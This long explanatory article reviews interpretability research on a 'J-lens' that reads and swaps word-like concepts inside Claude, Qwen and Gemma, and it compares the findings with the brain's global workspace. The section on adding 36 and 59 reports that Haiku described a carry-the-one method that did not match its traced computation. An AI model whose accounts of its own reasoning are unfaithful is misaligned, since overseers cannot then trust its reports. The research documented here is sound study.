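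The order fits a step-by-step calculation. By copying activations from one run of the model into another, the researchers confirmed that each number affected the result at about the depth where the J-lens had found it. Nanda was particularly impressed that the same depths emerged when they represented the numbers with averaged activations instead of J-lens vectors, because this makes it very unlikely that the lens created the pattern. He is less sure that the boundaries are as sharp as they look, because the team sampled only some of the layers.

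Claude can do arithmetic while writing about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens returned "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine" and later "seven", before switching to the next piece of the word being copied. Without the instruction, concepts like these almost never appeared. A concept appeared most when the model was told to concentrate on it, less when it was told to ignore it, and least when the concept wasn't mentioned. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

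The hidden word can also be one the model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight". When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so Claude had been using the planned ending to choose what led up to it.

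In another test, Claude's prompt contained a record of choices between A and B that ended in A, a statement that the latest outcome had made Claude happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. At the final full stop, the J-lens returned words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these plans between the two prompts reversed the choice in both directions. Nanda found this especially persuasive because a full stop is an odd place to store a strategy if the model is only predicting the next token.

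In another example, Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small") and answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens returned the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长 ("long"). Wendler and colleagues (2024) had seen earlier signs of this when they decoded the middle layers of multilingual models, which passed through something close to English before producing the target language.

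Nanda has reservations about the English words. A word and its translation probably have similar directions, so changing one partly changes the other. English tokens may also get more extreme scores, and so rank higher, simply because they are more common. He suspects that Chinese-made models use a mixture of languages. Later evidence supports this, so the hidden steps, if they are word-like, do not have to belong to one language. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B as it answered a riddle about Italy's old currency. They found the English token "Italy" at 344 combinations of layer and position, and the Chinese token for Italy at 102.

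### How often swaps work

Because good examples can come from a long search, the Anthropic team wrote 50 two-step factual prompts with known intermediate concepts and swapped each concept for another picked at random from the same category. The answer that fit the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps might have worked only because the vector for the intermediate concept, "ant", contained some of the vector for the answer, "6", which would mean the researchers were unknowingly inserting the answer. To check, they compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. If the intermediate worked only by carrying part of the answer, both swaps should start working at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, so Claude was using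 the intermediate at a depth where inserting the answer did not yet have its full effect.

Nanda considers a related possibility, that a model might complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" without identifying France as a separate step. It could pick up a general Frenchness from "champagne" and a request for a capital from the rest of the prompt, then add the two to get Paris. France and Paris would both be close to this Frenchness, so swapping either should work about equally well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate step worked considerably better than swapping the answer, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude.

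The researchers also tested whether different parts of the model use the same vector. They took prompts that ask different things about France, such as its capital, main language and continent, and made the same swap from France to China in each. Claude answered with China's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the correct answer for the new concept 76 times (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%).

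Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. Countries were the most reliable category, and number words did poorly. Claude may handle small numbers without the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would mean that the numbers are not word-like.

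### Is the word-linked part doing the work?

A successful swap shows that a J-lens vector can influence an answer, but not that it matters more than the model's other representations of the same concept. Claude's activations contain much that J-lens vectors do not capture, and some of that could be a wordless representation of "spider" that has most of the influence on the answer.

To compare the two, the researchers needed a representation of each concept that did not come from the J-lens. They recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Splitting these vectors gave the naming result described earlier, with a success rate of 59% for the J-space component and 5% for the remainder. Swapping the plain J-lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials.

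The remainder's 5% might still pass through the J-space, because later layers could detect the concept in the remainder and write it back there. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values in every layer and position, the 5% fell to zero.

In a second test of what Claude can report, the researchers told it that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what, if anything, it noticed. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to its activations on the user's message, Claude reported lightning only at the point in its reply where it named the thought. It named the planted concept in most trials. Adding just the J-space component of a concept vector worked nearly as well, while adding the remainder led to few reports even at several times the strength. The concepts the J-lens decodes in Claude therefore seem to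 overlap heavily with those Claude can report.

Tests that ask a model to report a concept favour a word-like component, because the model has to output the word. Two-step questions are a harder test, because the model never outputs the intermediate concept. For 90 such questions, the researchers averaged Claude's activations over other texts that implied the same intermediate concept through different clues and asked different things about it. They then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space component of the resulting vector, built from 25 J-lens vectors, typically explained 10–15% of its variance.

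| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept kept from re-entering the J-space | 6% |

The averages came from varied texts and questions, so the wording of one clue or the answer to one question can't easily explain the result. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

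The 6% is harder to interpret than the rest of the table. Blocking re-entry meant holding the original concept's word component in place, so the remainder had to carry the new concept while that component could still support the old answer. The result shows that the remainder cannot change the answer while the original word component is intact, but it may still contribute when both carry the same concept. Even the best swaps failed in about 40% of trials, some of which may have involved concepts that no set of single tokens expresses well.

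The term "global workspace" in the study's title comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once, including speech and reasoning. Nanda takes no position on this comparison with the brain, but he accepts that Claude has some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. The section "Processing in Claude that does not pass through words" discusses whether Claude needs this memory for everything it does.

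### Replications on open models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, received an advance draft and repeated several experiments on Qwen3.6-27B. They computed their J-lens from 25 prompts, where Anthropic used 1,000. This takes less compute and, judging by Anthropic's comparisons, should be almost as good.

Their results were mixed. The multilingual tests replicated for both reading and swapping. Telling the model to concentrate on a concept had a moderate effect on the J-lens, and swaps in the naming task had a weak positive effect. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda says this could be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude.

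In two-step factual recall, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more. We would expect this if France and Paris were both represented mainly as Frenchness. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included many such closely related pairs. If he is right, the test is weak evidence about multi-step reasoning in Qwen, and a successful swap is not enough to show that a model reasoned in steps.

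Wang and Reid later ran eleven kinds of experiment from the Anthropic study on the same Qwen model, with a lens computed from 1,000 prompts.

| Experiment | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped item reaches the top five in the naming task | 59–88% | 69% |
| Swapping the intermediate changes a two-step answer | 54–70% | 52% |
| One swap works across different questions | 40% | 42% |
| Model reports a planted concept | In most trials | Never |

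Wang and Reid's 52% on two-step prompts is better than it looks, because Qwen answered only 63% of those prompts correctly without any intervention. But they report no comparison with swaps of the answer, so this result does not settle Nanda's doubt. Qwen clearly failed to report planted concepts, which ranked 173rd at best among its possible outputs. So a model can use a word-like concept in its reasoning without being able to report one that someone has inserted.

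They also removed concepts instead of exchanging them. When they deleted the J-lens direction for the concept a prompt was about, 72% of Qwen's correct answers stayed correct. Deleting an unrelated word's direction changed no answers. Removing the ten J-lens directions that best rebuilt each activation left 64% correct, compared with 97% for ten random ones. The concept's direction clearly mattered, but Qwen could usually answer correctly without it. Part of the reason may be that a J-lens vector is a noisy estimate, so deleting it removes only some of the concept. Nanda gives this reason for caution about deletions in general.

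### Words that are present but unused

Zahedi and colleagues found some of the highest success rates for swaps, and also a clear case of a word that is easy to read but has little effect. They gave Gemma 3 4B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the token "Dallas", "Texas" was among the J-lens's top five words from layer 6. Across the American prompts that Gemma answered correctly, the state typically appeared at layer 7 with the J-lens, but only at layer 22 with the logit lens. When the researchers swapped the state for another at the city's token, Gemma gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. Swapping countries in the same way worked in 98%.

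"Texas" also appeared at the last token of the prompt, from layer 23. Swapping it there gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of American pairs, and the equivalent swap gave the new country's capital in at most 22% of the others. In the Dallas example, Gemma answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". The model had evidently worked out the capital from the copy of "Texas" at "Dallas" before the word reached the end of the prompt, so swapping it there came too late to change the reasoning. A chart of decoded words would have shown "Texas" in both places but not this difference.

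The order in which words appear can also mislead. At the last token, the state came before its capital in 92% of the American prompts, as expected if Gemma works in two steps. In 77% of the prompts about other countries, the capital appeared no later than the country, which suggests that Gemma had memorised which capital goes with which city. But swapping the country redirected nearly all of those answers. Either Gemma was using the country, or the new country's vector was enough to produce its capital. Anthropic's comparison of depths could help decide between these explanations, but Zahedi and colleagues did not run it.

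Using J-lens vectors to swap one input word for another worked in no more than 1% of pairs when the prompt asked for a word's opposite or its French translation. Copying the entire activation from a prompt containing the new word changed the answer in 80% of the antonym pairs and 88% of the translation pairs. Gemma was therefore using information in the activation, but that information wasn't in a form the J-lens could edit. By the time the lens could recognise most of these words, the model had already passed the relevant information to later tokens. Failed swaps like these are better evidence about the lens's limits than about whether the model's reasoning is word-like.

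Wang and Reid suggest that the J-lens has a more basic blind spot. They asked their models to think of an absent concept, given the name of its category, and the J-lens found no trace of it. They argue that the lens cannot detect anything that is not currently influencing the output, because it consists entirely of measured influences on output. But the J-lens averages those influences over many other texts, so a concept with no effect in the current prompt should still show up if the model stores it in a direction that usually leads to the word. "Nine" showed up this way while Claude was copying a sentence about a painting. Wang and Reid's argument is stronger if models store information they aren't using in some other format and convert it when they need it, because the J-lens would miss it until the conversion.

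Gurnee and colleagues list other gaps. "Prompt injection", the term for hostile instructions hidden in a text, appears in the J-lens as two separate words that the reader has to put together. Some readouts make no sense to anyone. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate. Claude might organise them with something like a grammar, but the J-lens would return the same kind of list either way.

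A vocabulary that includes whole phrases may reveal more. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found several in its J-lens readouts that mean roughly "what does this mean?" They appeared on puns, crossword clues, lines of poetry and gibberish, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. In one case they appeared at an unexpected line break, shortly before words for "song" and "poem". When the team pushed the activations away from these tokens, Qwen recognised fewer puns and rhymes. It normally pointed out the joke when told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, but after the intervention it listed the health benefits of eggs.

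If the tokens work as they appear to, Qwen has a word-like label for an operation it is about to perform, as well as for the things it is reasoning about. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. Deleting the tokens had little effect, and pushing activations away from them may have impaired the model more generally.

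## Processing in Claude that does not pass through words

The swaps in the previous section changed Claude's answers to questions that required it to work something out and then use the result. On other tasks, the same kind of swap changed nothing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude keeps writing in Spanish after researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The study also found that the J-space holds only a few ideas at a time. The evidence that most of Claude's thinking is wordless is still weaker than it looks.

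### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues counted how many J-lens vectors are active at once by rebuilding activations from more and more of them. Because adding even a random vector brings the copy slightly closer to the original, they stopped counting when the next J-lens vector helped no more than a random one would. The typical count was close to zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 from there until shortly before the output.

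These 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. In another experiment, Claude read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers checked which of the words were among the J-lens's top 25 tokens. After the single word "shark", the lens also returned "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When all the words came from one category, nearly the whole list showed up within the first few items, including words Claude had not reached yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma, however long the list became. That figure combines all the layers in which the J-space is active, and in a single layer the researchers found only one or two.

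The J-space cleared quickly when the topic changed. When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after one colour.

Claude can also hold two things at once, but it has some difficulty if one of them is a calculation. When told to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, it had both in the J-space at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When it was told to think about citrus fruits and calculate 3² − 2, the two almost never appeared at the same token. The answer appeared somewhere in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when Claude was given only the calculation.

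### What the other 90% contains

axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article, quotes Anthropic as saying that the J-space accounts for "less than a tenth of the overall activity" in Claude. That makes it sound as if more than nine tenths of Claude's reasoning happens without words. But the figure is a share of variance (at most 10%), which, as the first section showed, says little about what drives an answer.

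Even the vectors that the researchers extracted for ordinary concepts, all of which have names, lay mostly outside the J-space. Something can therefore lie outside the J-space and still belong to a concept that Claude has a word for.

Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping. The researchers examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, each with its own direction. After setting aside features that simply trigger the next word, they found that at most about 15% lined up with a few J-lens vectors. The others included features for the loop variable in code that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers.

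Anyone can understand these descriptions, so the features are describable even though the J-lens cannot decode them. They are also not what most people mean by reasoning. A model needs to keep track of page ranges to predict text well, just as a person typing needs to keep track of their fingers. (Sparse autoencoders do not always divide activations in the right places, so the 15% is a rough figure.)

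### The first third of the layers

The J-lens returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. Either these layers contain little that Claude could put into words, or they contain such content in a form that the lens cannot detect. The second explanation is plausible because the lens relates each layer to the end of the network, and the early layers are furthest from that end.

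One experiment suggests that the model's processing does change at this depth. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings, for example 60% of one and 40% of the other. Without the J-lens, they measured how close each layer's activation was to the activation for each country alone. In the early layers, the activation followed the blend, so a 60:40 mixture stayed about 60:40. From around layer 38 out of 100, it was usually close to one country or the other, and a small change in the blend could switch it from one to the other.

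The change at layer 38 is therefore unlikely to be just an effect of the lens. The early layers did hold both countries, though, and when the name was unblended, the country showed up in the J-lens after only a few layers. Zahedi and colleagues could also read country names in Gemma from layer 1. The early layers seem to lack words more for what the model has inferred than for what it has just read.

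The pattern may differ between models. According to axrlab, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel ran Anthropic's code on open models and found no clear division into early, middle and late layers. Nanda found one in Qwen, but it was less tidy than in Claude, and the middle part looked like two or three overlapping bands.

### Writing Spanish without "Spanish"

To find out what Claude does without the J-space, the researchers looked for tasks that need the same information but use it differently. They gave Claude eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. They then replaced the language's J-lens vector with another language's at the tokens of the question.

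Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". Claude then identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency used before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence had been inserted.

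"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks. Claude used the word to name the language and to answer questions about it, but not to write in it. Someone watching the readout could not have told these cases apart. Similarly, a chart of decoded words would have shown "Texas" in two places in Gemma, though only one of them mattered.

The swap did not change the passage, so Claude could still look back at the Spanish words. That is probably how it continued the text, since a run of Spanish words makes another one likely, with or without a label for the language. But the same words were available when Claude answered "French", and it did not use them to correct itself. This makes it hard to attribute the difference to the swap being too weak.

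### Information that enters only when needed

In a second experiment, Claude had to continue text broken into lines of similar width, which requires knowing roughly how many characters fit on a line. It broke its lines in about the right place. Unlike in the Spanish case, where the word was present but unused, no numbers appeared in the J-lens until a question called for one. Swapping every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties did not change where the line ended.

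When the researchers asked Claude how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one of the passages. Claude answered 46, and the swap changed its answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never had to write one, and the swap changed its answer from F to S. The results were similar across eleven passages. The section "How models add numbers and count characters" explains how a model can keep such a count without number words.

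The same thing happens with grammar. Claude correctly predicted that the next word in a passage was the adjective "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. When the researchers asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, fluent speakers can put a verb in the right tense without thinking of the word "past", and can usually name the tense if asked.

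The J-lens found no word in these experiments, but that may be a limitation of the lens. Better evidence comes from a test that measured the same property in two ways. The researchers showed Claude JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. They measured how strongly the J-lens returned "python". They also used a probe, a direction calculated from the difference between activations on real Python and on other code, and removed the J-space component from that direction.

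The instruction made "python" much stronger in the J-lens but barely moved the probe, whereas real Python code moved the probe a lot. In the verb tense test, a sentence that really was in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. Claude therefore seems to store some properties in two forms. One is tied to a word and can change when Claude is told to imagine something. The other tracks what the text is actually like and hardly changes in response to an instruction. This is probably the study's best evidence that Claude represents some things without using their names.

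### Removing the J-space

The experiments so far changed one word at a time. To see what Claude can do with most of the J-space gone, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position. They kept the vectors for any tokens Claude was about to write, so as not to block those tokens directly. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks at three strengths of removal, which differed in how many layers they covered.

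| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heaviest strength | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia from memory, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a cipher |
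| Smaller effect if Claude writes out its working | School maths problems, answered either directly or with a chain of thought |

Claude normally gets almost all two-step questions like the one about the spider's legs right, but the heaviest ablation reduced its score to nearly zero. In ordinary text, it usually still predicted the same next word. Where its predictions changed, it stayed fluent but lost track of something it had worked out from the context, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of a botanist behind a species name.

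The maths result fits the first section's account of chains of thought. When Claude writes an intermediate number down, the J-space has less to hold, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as moving the work onto the page.

However, part of the advantage may come from the ablation's design, which spared any token that Claude was about to output. When Claude uses a chain of thought, it writes out each intermediate number, and the ablation spares the number at that point. Without a chain of thought, Claude never writes these numbers, so the ablation can remove them everywhere. The comparison still shows that written working protects Claude from this kind of damage, but it probably overstates how much.

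The researchers call the tasks that survived "automatic" and the others "flexible". These labels fit the Spanish passages better than the fourteen tasks. Answering a trivia question from memory sounds as automatic as answering a multiple-choice exam question, yet only the trivia task collapsed. One difference is that Claude could choose from a few options or copy from the prompt in all five tasks that survived, but had to come up with its own words in the seven that collapsed. J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that lead to particular words, so removing them unsurprisingly makes the right words harder to find. Some of the damage may therefore be to Claude's choice of words and not to its reasoning.

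The study suggests that "automatic" could simply mean "does not need the J-space". In that case, saying that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition and would not help predict anything. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet tell in advance which tasks will need the J-space.

One result shows how hard such predictions can be. Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country it described or one it did not. When the researchers removed "France" from the earlier of the layers where the J-space is active, Claude could still name France as the country described. But when asked for a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as before. Of the two tasks, apparently only avoiding the obvious answer required the word in those layers.

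### Concepts with names the lens cannot find

If Claude can still do a task without the J-space, or if a swap fails, Claude may be working without words. It may also be using words longer than one token, which the J-lens cannot represent. When "photosynthesis" was the hidden step in a question, the J-lens produced at best the fragment "phot".

To get around this, the researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages and compared the result with the average for other words. On the photosynthesis question, the template lens ranked the full word first.

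The researchers could also change Claude's answers by swapping the new vectors. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian". After the researchers swapped the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, it answered "German". They could not get this result with the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names. In a larger test, the J-lens became much worse at finding and swapping hidden concepts as their names got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

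When the Tchaikovsky swap failed, Claude was using a direction connected with the composer's name. A researcher with only the J-lens could have taken the failure as a sign that Claude was thinking about him without words. The template lens also has faults, including a tendency to return the final answer too early, but they don't affect the conclusion about Tchaikovsky.

It is still unclear why the swaps of number words failed. In the test that applied one swap to many different questions, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, and number-word swaps worked in none. A swap in the line-width experiment did change 46 to 65, so Claude uses J-lens vectors for numbers at least some of the time.

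A J-lens list leaves out the relations between concepts, but these need not be wordless either. The lists for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would both contain "dog", "cat" and "chase". Claude can tell these sentences apart, so it must record somewhere who did the chasing. If that record is outside the J-space, it counts towards the 90%, but it could still be like language, since one of the main uses of grammar is to show who did what to whom.

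Another tool, the oracle lens, recovers some of these relations. It uses two additional trained models to describe an activation in a few short phrases. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and the error message the code was likely to produce. The J-lens might have returned "delete" and "keys" without showing what was wrong. The phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance on held-out text. This figure can't be compared directly with the J-space's 10%, because the researchers first rescaled the activations so that different directions counted more equally. Still, the result suggests that the share of a model's activity that words can capture depends on how many words the tool can use.

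There is also some evidence from outside Anthropic that the remainder can be put into words. In a forum comment, the interpretability researcher Viswanath described an experiment on Llama-70B, an open model from Meta. He divided concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, and inserted each into the model. The model denied noticing the remainder, but Viswanath found that the remainder affected its behaviour and that a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into sentences, could put it into words. If this holds up, some of what lies outside the J-space can be decoded even though the model cannot report it. The section "Translating a model's internal states into sentences" considers how far to trust such translations.

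### A possible wider workspace

In a commentary collected in Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long suggest that Claude may have a real workspace, which they call the W-space, and that the J-space only approximates it. The J-space has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", as well as for meaningless bits of punctuation. The W-space might have one representation for dogs, another for sheepdogs, and others for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on.

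If part of the W-space lies outside the J-space, ablating the J-space leaves that part in place, and tasks Claude can still do might depend on it. Tasks that do depend on it would not be automatic in the researchers' sense. Butlin and colleagues also point out that Claude's capacity may be larger than it appears, because the count leaves out any concept the J-lens cannot name.

One of Anthropic's own measurements supports the idea of a wider workspace. The researchers tested how strongly each layer's MLP responds to different directions and found that J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times the response of random directions. But in the first of the layers where the J-space is active, the sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space produced an even stronger response. The researchers take this as a sign that those features are closer to the true workspace than the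 J-lens vectors, each of which must correspond to a single token.

Butlin and colleagues also question whether Claude has a single workspace. Claude clearly has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. It is less clear that these form what Butlin and colleagues call a stream, in which representations compete for limited space and affect the rest of the model through shared machinery. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little connection between the two.

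Butlin and colleagues argue that the wide effects of J-lens vectors inside the model do not settle this, because the J-lens selects for directions that have large effects on the output. They are more interested in the attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that seem to specialise in copying J-space content between tokens. Switching off the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which Claude reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%. They want to know whether such heads carry all of the J-space or only fragments of it.

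### How the comparison with the brain holds up

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, begins by contrasting things a brain does unnoticed, such as adjusting posture and controlling breathing, with thoughts that a person can describe and use. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the workspace theory that inspired the study with Jean-Pierre Changeux, describe several close similarities between Claude's J-space and the workspace in the human brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and then discuss where the two differ.

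The most obvious difference at first was size, since people can hold only about three or four items in working memory, far fewer than the J-space's 25 vectors. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of these vectors were different aspects of one thing, and the later experiments with word lists support this. They propose treating the J-space's contents as a single state of mind instead of a couple of dozen separate thoughts.

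They also wanted to see evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing response in the brain when something enters awareness. The experiment with blended countries, which Anthropic added after their first draft, shows something similar. But in the brain, according to their theory, the workspace relies on particular cells with long connections, and signals that travel back and forth can keep a thought active. Claude uses the same units for everything, and within a forward pass information only moves forward.

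Dehaene and Naccache suggested a further test, based on experiments in which an animal learns to connect two events. If the events overlap in time, the animal can learn the connection without awareness, but if there is a gap between them, it seems to need awareness. In the version for Claude, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made it harder for Claude to predict "river" after a long gap, but not when the two words were next to each other. This test may show what the J-space is for better than comparing automatic and flexible tasks does, because researchers can vary the gap and keep everything else the same.

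The analogy does not imply that the contents of a workspace must be verbal, since Dehaene and Naccache believe that other animals have one too. People can be aware of a face or a planned movement, and they can report thoughts they did not experience in words, as Abigail did with her thought about Julio's truck. Anthropic found the J-space by looking for directions that lead to words, so it was bound to find verbal contents. But it could not have known beforehand that those contents would be so important for reasoning.

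### Why a workspace might be verbal

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why Claude's workspace might be mostly verbal. One is that a model that can act only by producing tokens benefits from an internal format close to tokens. Humans, by contrast, also act with their bodies, so they need to represent movements and the layout of a room, which are hard to put into words.

The other explanation involves input as well as output. The brain receives light and sound and sends commands to muscles, so it has to translate between the two. A language model mostly receives and produces tokens, so the simplest solution may be to represent what happens in between in terms of the same tokens.

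Nanda expects the parts of a network that share a concept to use the same direction for it, and also suggests how training might settle on the direction for the concept's name. Almost any direction would do, and each training example strengthens a somewhat arbitrary one. But the name's direction is useful whenever the model has to say the word, so over many examples the small pushes towards it add up, while the others cancel out. The shared direction would then end up close to the word's, even though the concept was never limited to the word.

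If output is what matters, a model that can also produce images should develop a visual part of its workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues predict that this could happen. The J-lens covers only text tokens, so to find this visual part, researchers would need a version based on the model's effects on the images it makes. A model that takes in images but writes only text could help separate the two explanations, since a visual workspace in such a model would be hard to explain by output alone.

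## How models add numbers and count characters

Claude can break lines in the right place without any number words appearing in the J-lens, so it must keep count in some other form. Researchers have worked out much of how one Claude model does this and how several models add. They can then compare the mechanism with the model's own account of its method.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds two-digit numbers in a single forward pass. They trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they drew a graph showing which features strengthen or weaken others. To find out what an arithmetic feature responds to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and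 plotted which sums activated the feature.

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph had two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, going from a feature for adding something near 57, to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, to one for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with last digits, going from a feature for numbers ending in 9, to one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, to one for sums ending in 5.

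The two paths together give the answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Either path alone would leave other possibilities, since a sum near 92 could be 89 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 15 or 75. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by as much as four and still lead to the right answer.

The 6-plus-9 feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Haiku also uses it outside arithmetic problems. It was active when Haiku had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

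The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the one-word answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training adjusted its internal numbers until the answers came out right. Nothing in that process required the method to match the explanation.

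Haiku does not write out its method or report it. The method is easy to describe in English, but a tool limited to single tokens would have trouble decoding it because no token means "near 92" or "ends in 5". In the multi-step sum discussed earlier, the J-lens found 21 and 42, the results of individual steps. The two paths here show how a model might get from one such result to the next.

Haiku's account is partly right, since it did use the last digits 6 and 9. It may also have taken the question as a request to justify the answer. The researchers could also have missed a carry, because the replacement model copies Haiku imperfectly. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

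### Looking for the carry

Other models do hold information about carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B. Carries, sums and individual digits became readable at successively deeper layers, which looks like a step-by-step calculation.

But a readable carry, like a decoded word, may be a by-product that the model doesn't use, since the numbers in the prompt already determine whether a column adds up to ten or more. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this on Olmo-3-7B, an open model available in versions from several stages of its training. Probes read the carries about equally well in an early version and the final one. Dalton then paired problems that differed in whether a particular column received a carry, and copied activations from one problem into the other.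 If the model used the carry, one digit of the answer should change and the rest should stay the same, as when 4,582 becomes 4,682.

This rarely happened. A method that learned which part of the activation to swap gave the expected answer in 1.6% of 64 pairs for the early version and 12.5% for the final one. Copying the activations of the eight tokens just before the model calculated the column never did. Dalton acknowledges that the model might still use carries, either spread over places that these swaps missed or stored in a more complicated format.

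Carries seemed to matter more when Olmo wrote them down. Dalton blocked the model's attention to individual statements in its chain of thought and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the final version, blocking statements about carries had a larger effect than blocking random statements. "I carried the 1" may therefore be a poor description of how a model adds in one pass, but a much better one of how it adds when it writes out its working.

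### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, seem to add numbers below 100 in a way similar to adding hours on a clock face. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, and you can find this by moving around the clock without carrying digits.

You can find the last digit of 6 + 9 by adding angles on a clock with the digits 0 to 9 spaced 36° apart. The 6 is at 216° and the 9 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and the digit at 180° is 5. The full turn corresponds to the carried 1 and doesn't change the position on the clock.

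A model can store a position on the circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. For 6 these are (−0.81, −0.59), and for 9 they are (0.81, −0.59). Two formulas from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y = (−0.59)(0.81) + (−0.81)(−0.59) = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, so the last digit is 5.

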